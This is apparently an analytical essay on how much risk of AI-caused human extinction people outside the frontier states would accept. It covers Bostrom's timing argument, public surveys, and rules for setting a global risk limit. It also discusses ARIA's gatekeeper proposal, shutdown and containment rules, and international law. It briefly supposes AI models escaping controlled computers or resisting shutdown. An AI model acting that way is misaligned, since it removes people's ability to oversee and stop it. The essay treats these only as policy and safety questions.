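The assumption in Jones's model that matters most for outside populations is that everyone gets the same growth. He notes that people in the poorest countries, and poor people in the United States, should be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards. His utility function can be used to calculate how much more risk they would accept, and how that changes if most of the gains go to others.

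Let utility be 6 + ln(c), with average American consumption as c = 1 and death at 0. Someone who now consumes c, and would consume c′ if the AI succeeded, breaks even at a risk of death p when

(1 − p) × (6 + ln c′) = 6 + ln c

| Consumption now | Consumption if the AI succeeds | Utility now | Utility if it succeeds | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.00 | 6.69 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4.61 | 5.31 | 13% |
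| 0.25 | 0.275 | 4.61 | 4.71 | 2% |

Doubling consumption adds 0.69 to each person's utility, but the poorer person has less utility to lose, so she would accept a slightly higher risk than the American. If her consumption rises by only 10%, her break-even risk falls to 2%, and she would reject a 5% risk that the American would accept. Her consumption would need to rise by about 70% for her to accept as much risk as he does.

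Outside populations may also gain from AI, and a given gain can be worth more risk to poor people. But how much risk is worth accepting depends on the gain they can expect to receive, and nobody has guaranteed them one.

The result depends on the curvature of the utility function, however. If γ is 2 and ū is 7, the values Jones fits to American data, the poorer person would accept a 40% risk to double her consumption and an 11% risk to raise it by a tenth. The American would accept only about 8% to double his, so she would accept a larger risk than he would even if she missed most of the benefit. But the same function gives negative utility to anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, which would mean that much of humanity would be better off dead. It is therefore a poor guide to how much a Nigerian farmer values her life.

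### Bostrom's case for taking the risk

Nick Bostrom did as much as anyone to make extinction from AI a serious subject, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he argues that people alive today may have good reason to accept a high risk of it. Some critics say that if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" too, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest will follow within decades. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. She might die on the table, but she will certainly die fairly soon without it.

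His simplest calculation gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the same reasoning would allow a risk of up to 33%.

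Another option is to delay launch while safety research lowers the risk, though people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's models the best delay is usually less than ten years, and often much less. The case for launching soon is stronger when safety research progresses very quickly, because the danger soon disappears, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Bostrom would often prefer to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years, since researchers could learn most about safety from the finished system.

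Bostrom adds that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than young, comfortable people. Poor countries have younger populations, but he thinks their people still have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries. If policy should give extra weight to the worst off, it should therefore favor an earlier launch. This challenges the idea that outside populations have a special claim to a strict limit on risk, because it suggests that many of them would be better off with a loose one.

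He leaves aside the possibility that citizens of the leading country will benefit more than others. One way to include it is to suppose that the farmer in Nigeria has only some chance of getting the new treatments, and otherwise lives another 40 years as before. Her break-even risks would be these:

| Her chance of getting the treatments | If they give 1,400 years | If they give 60 years |
|---|---|---|
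| 100% | 97% | 33% |
| 10% | 77% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.5% |

Unequal access doesn't defeat Bostrom's argument if the treatments would let people live for 1,400 years, because even a small chance of such a long life is worth a lot when every added year counts equally. If the treatments bring more ordinary gains, a person's access to them matters a great deal. The dispute therefore depends partly on how long superintelligence could keep people alive, which nobody knows.

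The answer also depends on whether twice as many years of life are worth twice as much. Bostrom admits that few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining life or die at once. To allow for this, some of his models give later years less value, using a curvature of 0.26 taken from health economics. The adjustment is mild, since someone with that attitude would still accept about a 40% chance of immediate death to double her remaining years.

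### Replies to Bostrom

The surgery comparison raises the problem of consent, because surgeons need a patient's consent and this operation would be on everyone at once. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Häggström doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, but he thinks the consent of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum. By that standard, a company in California doesn't have permission to act for Nigerians just because a calculation shows they would benefit.

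Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts only people alive now. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He warns in his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors would affect which timing is best overall. Counting only people alive now makes a large difference to how much risk is acceptable. The earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more. For example, an old man with a year to live has little to lose from extinction if he cares only about himself.

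Few people care only about themselves. In an online discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end, and that adding up years of life misses both. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, but he expects it roughly to cancel out, because a grandmother might want to delay superintelligence for her grandchildren's sake while they might want to hurry it for hers. The wish for humanity to continue doesn't cancel out in this way, because nobody has a similarly strong opposite wish on behalf of the old.

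Häggström considers it paternalistic to argue that people are confused and that Bostrom's calculation shows what they would want if they thought clearly. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he rejects a kind that offers people very long lives at a 95% risk of killing everybody. He predicts that an ordinary person would reject even a 1% risk. One reader told him that he would "absolutely accept 1%" and think seriously about 20%. Häggström conceded that his evidence was anecdotal, but said that people should at least be asked before anyone takes the risk.

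### The Faust parameter

Scott Aaronson suggested a "Faust parameter" of 2% in *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while he was working on safety at OpenAI. This is the highest catastrophic risk he would personally accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions.

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that the 2% figure was the risk he would accept, not his estimate of the danger, as some readers had thought. He then estimated the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and this also came to about 2%. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

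The benefit in Aaronson's definition is knowledge, such as a quantum theory of gravity or an explanation of consciousness. A computer scientist may value such knowledge more than a farmer does, and a malaria vaccine less. A 2% chance that everyone dies amounts to 164 million expected deaths, so it matters whose preferences determine the acceptable risk. Aaronson gives only his own answer, and surveys are the obvious way to learn other people's.

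### What Australians would accept

The University of Queensland's *Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 933 Australians about trades between catastrophic risk and benefit. Its technical report dates from 26 November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Australia doesn't build frontier AI, so the respondents are among the people exposed to risks that other countries create, though they live in a rich country.

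Noetel (2026), who led the survey, uses its results to argue for stronger regulation in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. Of the 933 respondents, 80% favoured delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Random error alone is about three percentage points either way, so the first result is a clear majority and the last is close to an even split.

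These answers differ greatly from Bostrom's arithmetic, which would allow a 33% risk for 20 extra years of life. The case for a ten-year delay is more evenly balanced. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during the delay. If a catastrophe means that everyone dies, cutting its probability by 4.5 percentage points prevents about 370 million expected deaths. Waiting would therefore save more lives unless an immediate launch prevented more than about 60% of the ordinary deaths in that decade. People can support the delay without any special fear of extinction if they doubt that new medicines could reach so many people so quickly, or if they care about future generations.

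The question also assumes that a delay would work. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Developers might carry on in secret or move to less careful countries, or governments might build an oppressive system of control to enforce the pause. Respondents who had those dangers in mind might have answered differently.

Other results suggest that the risk people say they would accept depends heavily on how pollsters ask. In the same survey, 94% said AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. A 1% risk is 300,000 times higher, yet only half refused it when it came with large benefits. A risk per flight is hard to compare with a single risk to the whole world, but many respondents probably hold a strict general standard that they would relax for large enough benefits.

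### Seven countries, including Brazil, India and South Africa

Australians don't represent the billions of people in poorer countries, who are often more optimistic about AI. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They set quotas for age, gender and education so that each sample would resemble the country's adults. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and was either national or international. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

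In the seven countries combined, people chose proposals that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals that favoured innovation. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on economic growth. That would fit Jones's view that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, although the survey asked about jobs, police and weapons, not extinction.

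Within countries, the evidence points the other way. Respondents with high incomes, good education and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern from a survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Richer people were more optimistic about AI, while women and people on lower incomes worried more about its effects. If poverty alone made people willing to take risks with AI, poorer respondents should have been more willing than richer ones. Perhaps they expect a smaller share of the gains, as in the last row of the consumption example, but the surveys can't confirm that.

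In this survey, people in every country outside the two main frontier states (Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain) preferred international regulation to national regulation. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg connect this pattern to each country's competitive position. People in Brazil also slightly preferred companies to governments as regulators, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference between them. So people can want an international say while distrusting their own government or thinking it unable to do the job.

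### Unfamiliar risks and the difference between an answer and consent

Many people who answer questions about a 1% or 5% risk of catastrophe may never have thought about such a risk before. In October 2025, the polling company Roy Morgan asked 1,413 Australians by text message whether AI presented a risk of human extinction in the next two decades. Three-quarters said no. Some presumably meant that the risk was small, since they could only answer yes or no, but others would have to assume a risk they don't believe in to answer the Queensland survey's questions.

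Trippenbach and colleagues tested different messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that warnings about extinction were the least likely to move them to action, in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Because they were looking for an effective campaign, they measured what motivates people, not how much risk people would accept, and someone who doesn't respond to a warning about extinction hasn't necessarily agreed to the risk. They also cite polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, even though AI ranks low when people list the most important problems.

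Broader questions about optimism are an even weaker guide to how much risk people would accept. Macdonald, in *Government light touch regulation*, cites a 2025 survey of 48 countries in which 42% of people, on average, thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. That figure doesn't show how large they thought either was. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes in nine countries, measures the two separately because a person can think AI both very beneficial and very dangerous. Someone who tells a pollster that she welcomes AI may be thinking of translation and help with homework, which carry no risk of extinction.

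Even a well-informed survey answer would not be consent. A patient who tells a pollster that she would accept a 1% risk of death for a longer life can still refuse the operation, but people surveyed about AI cannot refuse the risk. The benefits in the question are also hypothetical, since no developer has promised Australians 20 more years of life.

For this reason, refusals deserve more weight than acceptances. If half of a population would turn down a 1% risk even with large benefits guaranteed, a developer can't claim that everyone would obviously agree to the same risk without the guarantee. The other half's willingness is a reason to find out what they want in return, but it doesn't give the developer permission. None of these surveys asked people in Nigeria or Indonesia how much risk of catastrophe they would accept, and asking them the Queensland questions would be a cheap way to start.

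## How the claims of outside populations would change a safety specification

If pollsters asked everyone in the world how much risk of catastrophe they would accept from a new AI system, someone would still have to combine about eight billion answers into a single limit, ε. The rule used to combine them can change ε by a factor of thousands. Even a strict ε might do little to protect people outside the frontier states if it covered only one system at a time, or if the developer's world model described only rich countries.

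### From many tolerances to one limit

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose 340 million Americans accept a 1% risk, 1.4 billion Chinese 0.5%, 5.4 billion people elsewhere 0.01%, and another billion outsiders 0.0001%, or one in a million. If Americans decide alone, ε is 1%. The table shows ε under three other rules.

| Rule | Counting only Americans and Chinese | Counting everyone |
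|---|---|---|
| Average tolerance | 0.6% | 0.13% |
| Median person's tolerance | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Strictest tolerance (a veto) | 0.5% | 0.0001% |

The average assumes that one person's boldness can make up for another's refusal:

(0.34 × 1% + 1.4 × 0.5% + 5.4 × 0.01% + 1 × 0.0001%) / 8.14 ≈ 0.13%

Americans and Chinese are about a fifth of the people in this example, but they contribute 95% of the sum. If all 6.4 billion outsiders accepted no risk, the average would still be about 0.13%. Outsiders lower the average because there are so many of them, and their level of caution makes almost no difference.

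The median gives outside populations much more influence, but it ignores how far anyone is from the middle, so a billion people would face 100 times the risk they accept. A veto protects those people, but it lets any one person block what everyone else wants. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such rules express different moral priorities, and recommends that researchers report who defines a safety constraint and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. At present, the company that builds the model usually defines the constraints. In voting theory, a dictatorship is a rule that always follows one voter's preferences. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) suggests that an AI system with no way to take in anyone's preferences is "an even more extreme form of dictatorship".

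Some rules fall between the median and the veto. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how to derive a society's consent from the options each person accepts. Its simplest rule allows any option that at least a fixed share of people accept. If everyone who accepts a risk also accepts smaller ones, 88% of people in the example accept a limit of 0.01%, 21% accept 0.5% and 4% accept 1%. Requiring half of the people to agree would allow a limit of 0.01%, while requiring 90% would allow only 0.0001%.

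A fixed share can override a minority that objects very strongly, so Dong and colleagues also consider letting a group block the options it likes least, in proportion to its size. The cautious billion, who are 12% of the population, could block the one they like least out of ten. This gives power to whoever draws up the options, because a developer could add absurdly dangerous proposals and the minority would use up its veto on those.

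Another of their principles rejects an option that some people oppose if everybody accepts a different one. In the example everybody accepts 0.0001%, so the limit the cautious want would be adopted. But Americans might reject such a strict limit because it would delay new medicines, and then no limit would satisfy everyone. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, show how to find an option that every party accepts or prove that none exists. If none exists, they argue, designers should change the options, for example by adding safeguards, instead of searching for a compromise.

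They also allow mixtures, such as sending 90% of requests to a powerful but risky model and 10% to a safer one. A mixture might satisfy people who care about average performance, but it would do little to prevent extinction because the risky model would still be running. The number of questions grows at least in proportion to the number of parties, so the method might work for 193 governments but not for eight billion people.

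### Exaggeration and bargaining

People who know how their answers will be combined may misstate the risk they accept. Under a veto, anyone can get a stricter limit by exaggerating her caution. Under an average, people can hardly lower the limit by understating the risk they accept, but they can raise it by overstating that risk. If Americans claimed to accept a 10% risk, the average would rise from 0.13% to 0.51%.

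Using the geometric mean, which averages the powers of ten, would prevent this and give 0.013%. But people would again be able to lower the result by pretending to be more cautious than they are. If the cautious billion claimed to accept only a one-in-a-trillion risk, the result would fall to about 0.0025%, and a single answer of zero would bring it to zero.

The median is harder to manipulate, because a person who already accepts less risk than the median gains nothing by naming an even lower figure. Exaggerating helps her only if she can sell her agreement. For example, a government that speaks for 200 million people might claim to accept almost no risk, hoping developers would offer it money or computing power to change its mind.

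Bargaining includes such payments. Each side compares an offer with what will happen if the talks fail, and can trade some safety for something else it wants. Suppose that tightening ε from 1% to 0.1% would cost developers $300 billion and be worth $900 billion to outsiders, for a joint gain of $600 billion. The mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution would split that gain equally. If developers may release at 1% whenever talks fail, outsiders have to pay them $600 billion for the stricter limit, and each side ends up $300 billion better off. If outsiders have a right to the 0.1% limit, they keep it without paying, because developers would have to offer them at least $900 billion to give it up and would save only $300 billion.

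The limit is 0.1% if outsiders have a recognised claim. Without one, they would have to pay for that limit, and if they couldn't afford to, the limit would stay at 1%. A recognised claim would therefore matter more to Nigeria than to Norway, which could more easily afford to pay.

Giving outside populations a part in the choice could also raise ε. If the 5.4 billion people badly wanted new medicines and accepted a 2% risk, the median would be 2% and the average about 1.5%, both higher than the limit Americans would have set alone. Americans would then have grounds to object, because a majority of the world would be exposing them to more danger than they accept. One remedy would be to apply the stricter of the frontier state's limit and the world's. This would protect both populations, but it would let either one delay treatments that the other needs.

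### A limit for each system and a limit for the world

Even a low ε can permit a large total risk if it applies separately to each release, as Häggström warned about a 2% limit. If each of n releases carries an independent risk p, the total risk is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Risk also accumulates across systems under the example's median limit of 0.01% per system. Stanford's list of notable AI models for 2025 has 89 entries. If every model carried the full 0.01% risk, ten years at that pace would bring a total risk of about 8.5%. Most of those models were probably far too weak to come near the limit, so the real total would be lower, but a per-system limit would not prevent it from reaching 8.5%.

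The formula assumes that the risks are independent, which may be wrong. If all the models shared one hidden flaw, they would tend to be all dangerous or all safe, and the total risk could stay close to the risk from a single release. A regulator that didn't know how the risks were connected could still cap the total and divide it among the releases. A 1% cap over 50 releases would allow about 0.02% for each.

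Companies often use a different standard, *marginal risk*, which is the increase in danger over a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers choose different baselines, including their own previous model and competitors' models. It warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each step looks small while the total danger grows. If each model were 10% riskier than the last, the 25th successor would be about 11 times as risky as the original.

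A cap on total risk avoids that problem, but someone has to divide it among companies and states. Allocating shares by past releases would protect the leading developers and might leave nothing for a Nigerian company founded in 2035. India raised a similar objection to strict climate limits. Dividing a 1% total risk by population would give outsiders about 0.79 percentage points and Americans 0.04. American companies would then have to buy shares from countries that didn't need theirs.

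Giving outside countries tradable shares of the total permitted risk would bring them money and some control. But if Nigeria sold its share, Indonesians would also bear the added risk without having any part in the sale. The total would therefore have to be acceptable before anyone traded shares in it.

### Definitions, world models and evidence

The definition of a catastrophe may matter to outsiders as much as ε does. If the threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, an event that killed everyone in Nigeria would fall far short of it. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), California's law on frontier AI sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Outsiders could ask for a definition that also covered the death of a tenth of any country's people. For Tuvalu that would be about 1,000 deaths, so the definition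 might also need a minimum number of deaths.

The specification must also state whether lives saved can offset lives lost. If an AI system prevented two million deaths in the United States and caused one million in Nigeria, the world's death toll would fall. The sample specification in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) wouldn't allow this exchange. It limits the probability that someone suffers a harm she would have escaped had the AI done nothing, so the million deaths in Nigeria count in full. This suits outsiders, but it has a loophole. If a rival's model would have caused the same catastrophe anyway, a developer could argue that its own model added no harm, since nobody would have escaped.

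A low threshold won't protect people whom the world model describes badly. Suppose the threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, and an AI-designed virus would infect half of humanity and kill 10% of those infected where hospitals are good, but 30% elsewhere. A model built on American data that applied the 10% rate everywhere would predict 410 million deaths, well below the threshold. If five billion people lived in places with weak hospitals, the toll would be about 910 million, which is above it. The verifier's proof would be correct for either model, but a proof based on the first wouldn't apply to the real world.

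Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err toward overestimating danger. Outsiders could insist that the model cover effects on their own hospitals, power grids and food supplies. Most developers don't have good data on these, so researchers in the countries concerned would have to help build the model.

The burden of proof can matter more than a large change in ε. Suppose the evidence is consistent with any risk between 0.001% and 1%, and ε is 0.01%. The developer may release the system if critics must show that it exceeds the limit, but not if the developer must show that it meets the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues would put the burden on developers once a system passed some level of risk or capability. Häggström also wants developers to show convincingly, before release, that the risk is small.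 The case for this is strongest for people outside the frontier states, because they have the least access to the evidence that critics would need.

Guaranteed safe AI could make it easier for outsiders to check a company's safety claims. A small program can check a mathematical proof that a large AI system took months to find, so a regulator in Abuja could verify an American company's proof without building an AI system of its own. The regulator would also need assurance that the proof concerned the model the company was actually running. Cryptographic methods may be able to provide that assurance without revealing the company's secrets. But outsiders also need to judge the assumptions in the world model the proof relies on, which they can't do if the company keeps them secret. Ziosi and colleagues report that risk standards already call for organisations to identify the communities they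 affect, but that methods for involving those communities remain limited or little used.

### Britain's attempt to plan the deliberation

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has paid researchers to work on some of these questions. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes its £59 million programme. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, was also lead author on the guaranteed safe AI framework. His 2024 plan would let powerful AI act in the world only through a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checked those actions against an agreed specification.

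Dalrymple saw a danger that if researchers learned to build AI that reliably followed any specification, people might write specifications without hearing from everyone affected. One strand of the programme would therefore develop ways for diverse groups to deliberate about acceptable risks, work out bargaining solutions and decide whether a release should go ahead. ARIA offered £3.4 million for this strand and later announced that it had funded six teams from fields including economics, law and philosophy.

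The plan did not define who counted as affected. Most of its examples were uses such as power grids and clinical trials, where the people affected are easier to identify than in a global catastrophe. Its proposals for technical collaboration abroad favoured the few countries whose researchers are exempt from a British security check, which do not include Nigeria or Indonesia.

AI then advanced faster than the programme had expected. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would probably soon arrive anyway. ARIA cancelled an £18 million machine-learning project and put the money into mathematical tools. It later dropped a planned round of work on physical systems in favour of cybersecurity. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

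In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026 still includes the deliberation strand, which studies how stakeholders can deliberate about acceptable risks and how to combine their preferences. It adds the question of how one organisation can produce proofs that another can trust. But the description of the strand no longer mentions decisions about whether to release a system, and Ammann considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before.

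The teams have produced useful theory, including the work by Dong and colleagues on collective consent. But the programme could not give outsiders authority over American or Chinese companies, and its best chance of influencing them was the international agreement that now looks less likely. A country that wanted to use the programme's methods would still have to persuade the frontier states to accept the result.

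### Nuclear limits and company thresholds

Nuclear regulators have used numerical limits for decades. Ziosi and colleagues report that in Britain, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

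The British figures equal the two strictest tolerances in the invented example, 0.01% and 0.0001%, but adopting them for AI would be a mistake. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) distinguishes *individual risk*, one person's yearly chance of dying, from *societal risk*, the chance of an event that kills many people. The two can be very different at a power station, but they are the same for extinction, because each person's chance of dying in it is the chance that everyone does. A limit of one in 10,000 a year, which may be tolerable for one plant's neighbours, would allow about a 1% chance of human extinction every century.

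Regulators can address this with a *societal risk curve*, which sets a lower permitted frequency for events that kill more people. For example, if they allowed an event with 1,000 deaths once in 1,000 years and lowered the frequency in proportion to the toll, an event with 820 million deaths would be permitted only once in 820 million years. The forecasting panel's lowest estimate for AI, 0.08% by 2030, implies a rate more than 100,000 times higher.

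AI companies mostly use *capability thresholds* instead. If tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, the company must add safeguards. The threshold includes no estimate of how likely an attack is or how many people it would kill, and it is the same whether or not the victims live near a hospital. Its advantage is that companies can test for it today.

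Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the published safety policies of 12 companies with practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its policy used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. Many companies also wrote that they "may consider" steps as serious as a pause, so an outsider could not tell whether they had broken their commitments. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may be more careful in practice than its policy requires, but people in Lagos can't rely on precautions that no company has promised to take.

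Who sets the limit is a separate issue. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy experts should estimate risks and society should decide which ones to accept. They accuse AI developers of making that decision themselves, and of using speculation about extinction and a race with China to justify weaker standards. Someone can accept their point about experts while taking extinction more seriously than they do. But in their model a country's own institutions set limits for its own technology, so people abroad would still have no say.

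### If nobody can measure the probability

A limit on probability may seem empty if nobody can tell whether a system meets it. Engineers can estimate the risk from a reactor because they can list most of the ways it might fail. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that traced possible accidents back to failed parts and human mistakes, gave each of these causes a probability and combined the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, explain that this is hard to repeat for AI because a general-purpose system can fail in ways nobody has listed, and the harm depends on what people do with it.

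Researchers are trying to adapt the method to AI. They choose a scenario, such as a cyberattack, split it into steps and use tests and expert judgement to estimate how much AI raises the chance of success at each step. They then simulate the attack many times on a computer to produce a range of possible damage. In most of these models, they treat the estimates as independent, which is rarely justified. Ten estimates form 45 pairs, and the two estimates in any pair could be related. The research also focuses more on misuse of AI for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction than on loss of control, so it can't yet provide a reliable figure for extinction.

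A regulator doesn't always need a precise figure, though, because it only has to know whether the risk is above or below the limit. The sceptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12% by 2100 and the concerned forecasters' estimate of 20% are both above a total limit of 0.01%. If the total limit were 1%, only the concerned forecasters' estimate would exceed it, and the regulator could not avoid the dispute about measurement.

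When the evidence can't show whether a system is safe enough, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. If developers have it, a strict ε works as a ban on the most powerful systems until someone finds a way to show that they are safe. Critics could fairly reply that anyone who wants a ban should argue for one openly. With a stated number, though, developers know what they would have to show to end the ban, and Stelling and colleagues point out that an explicit tolerance makes any later weakening visible. Without one, a company sets the acceptable risk through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders have no figure to dispute.

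Outsiders could also ask for rules that don't depend on a probability. One might forbid a developer to run a model that it can't shut down, and another might require it to stop training if a model escapes its controlled computers. Jackson and colleagues describe proposals to combine absolute guarantees against a few such events with probability estimates for other dangers. These rules cover only dangers that somebody has thought of, but they are easier to check, since an inspector can test a shutdown procedure and can't observe a 0.01% risk. For a country with few AI specialists, a short list of rules that it can check is probably more useful than a very low ε that only the developers know how to calculate.

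## International law and the positions of governments on AI risk

A country that wanted the frontier states to limit catastrophic AI risk could argue that international law already requires them to, or try to negotiate a new agreement. The legal arguments are stronger now than those Australia had in 1973, when it sued France over nuclear fallout, but no international court has considered them in a case about AI. There has been more activity in diplomacy. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

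### Whether states already have a duty to regulate AI

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the Hong Kong law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They start from the *precautionary principle*. In the version that governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle comes from environmental law, but treaties on chemicals and biotechnology use it too. Druzin and colleagues conclude that it now covers grave, uncertain dangers to people in general, including AI.

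They then connect the principle to due diligence, the duty of care behind the no-harm rule. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that states sponsoring deep-seabed mining companies must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even if the evidence is insufficient.

States must also cooperate. In 2001, Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop a British nuclear-fuel plant on the Irish Sea. The tribunal didn't stop the plant, but it held that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to exchange information about the risks and work out how to deal with them. An outside state could ask for at least the same cooperation from a state developing frontier AI.

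The last part of the argument is the right to life, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects. A state must not kill people arbitrarily, and it must protect them from other threats to life, including those from private companies and natural disasters. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, says this duty covers "reasonably foreseeable threats" and that a state can break it even if nobody dies. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if the cause lies in its territory. On this reasoning, the United States owes a farmer in Nigeria some protection from AI companies in California. Those companies have no direct duties to her under human rights law, so the state has to control them through licensing, security rules and supervision.

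Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity. In cases about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to someone's life. Druzin and colleagues think this test suits threats to particular people, but that dangers to a whole society call for precaution. They cite a complaint that Torres Strait Islanders brought against Australia, in which the Human Rights Committee considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. The case only partly supports their argument, because the committee found in 2022 that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to their homes and culture, but not their right to life.

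### Uncertain risk, unclear standards and missing courts

The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that governments should wait until they know more, because the benefits of AI are certain while the existential risk is disputed. Druzin and colleagues reply that the law calls for cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection, which is different from weighing protection against profit. They add that Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability.

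This reply is only partly convincing. Forecasters assign probabilities to an AI catastrophe, even though they disagree widely. Sunstein's general objection, that precaution can forbid both action and inaction, also applies to AI if delay would lead to deaths that new medicines could have prevented. And knowing the cheapest way to reach a level of protection doesn't settle which level a government should choose. The argument may show that states must do something about catastrophic AI risk, but it doesn't give a value for ε.

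Courts have not settled what precautions a state must take against catastrophic AI risk. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that states have no uniform understanding of the precautionary principle, and they leave the form of regulation to later work. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. Human rights courts also let states choose how to protect life. The United States could therefore argue that it had chosen voluntary testing and ordinary liability law for that purpose, and a judge would have no settled standard for calling them inadequate.

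A rule requiring developers to prove their systems safe would avoid some of this difficulty. In 1995, when New Zealand tried to reopen its case against France, Judge Weeramantry favoured such a rule because the party creating a danger holds most of the information about it. But in 2010 the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof.

Finding a court that could hear a claim is even harder. Druzin and colleagues turn to human rights law partly because it already has tribunals, but these have little power over the states developing frontier AI. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States has ratified it but doesn't let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and it has not accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction. Other states may complain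 to the committee about the United States, but that procedure leads only to conciliation.

The European Court of Human Rights hears cases only against European states, and it takes a narrower view of duties to people abroad. In 2024 it rejected claims by six young people from Portugal against 32 other countries over their greenhouse gas emissions, because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction. If other courts agreed, the Nigerian farmer would have no claim against the United States, even in a court with power over it.

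The argument might work better against governments outside the frontier states, which owe the same duty to their own people. A Dutch citizen could argue that the Netherlands must use its influence over ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Outside states could also do as the Pacific islanders did and have the General Assembly ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, in this case on what due diligence requires of a state that is home to frontier developers. They would need a majority of votes but not the consent of the United States or China.

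### The UN meetings of September 2026

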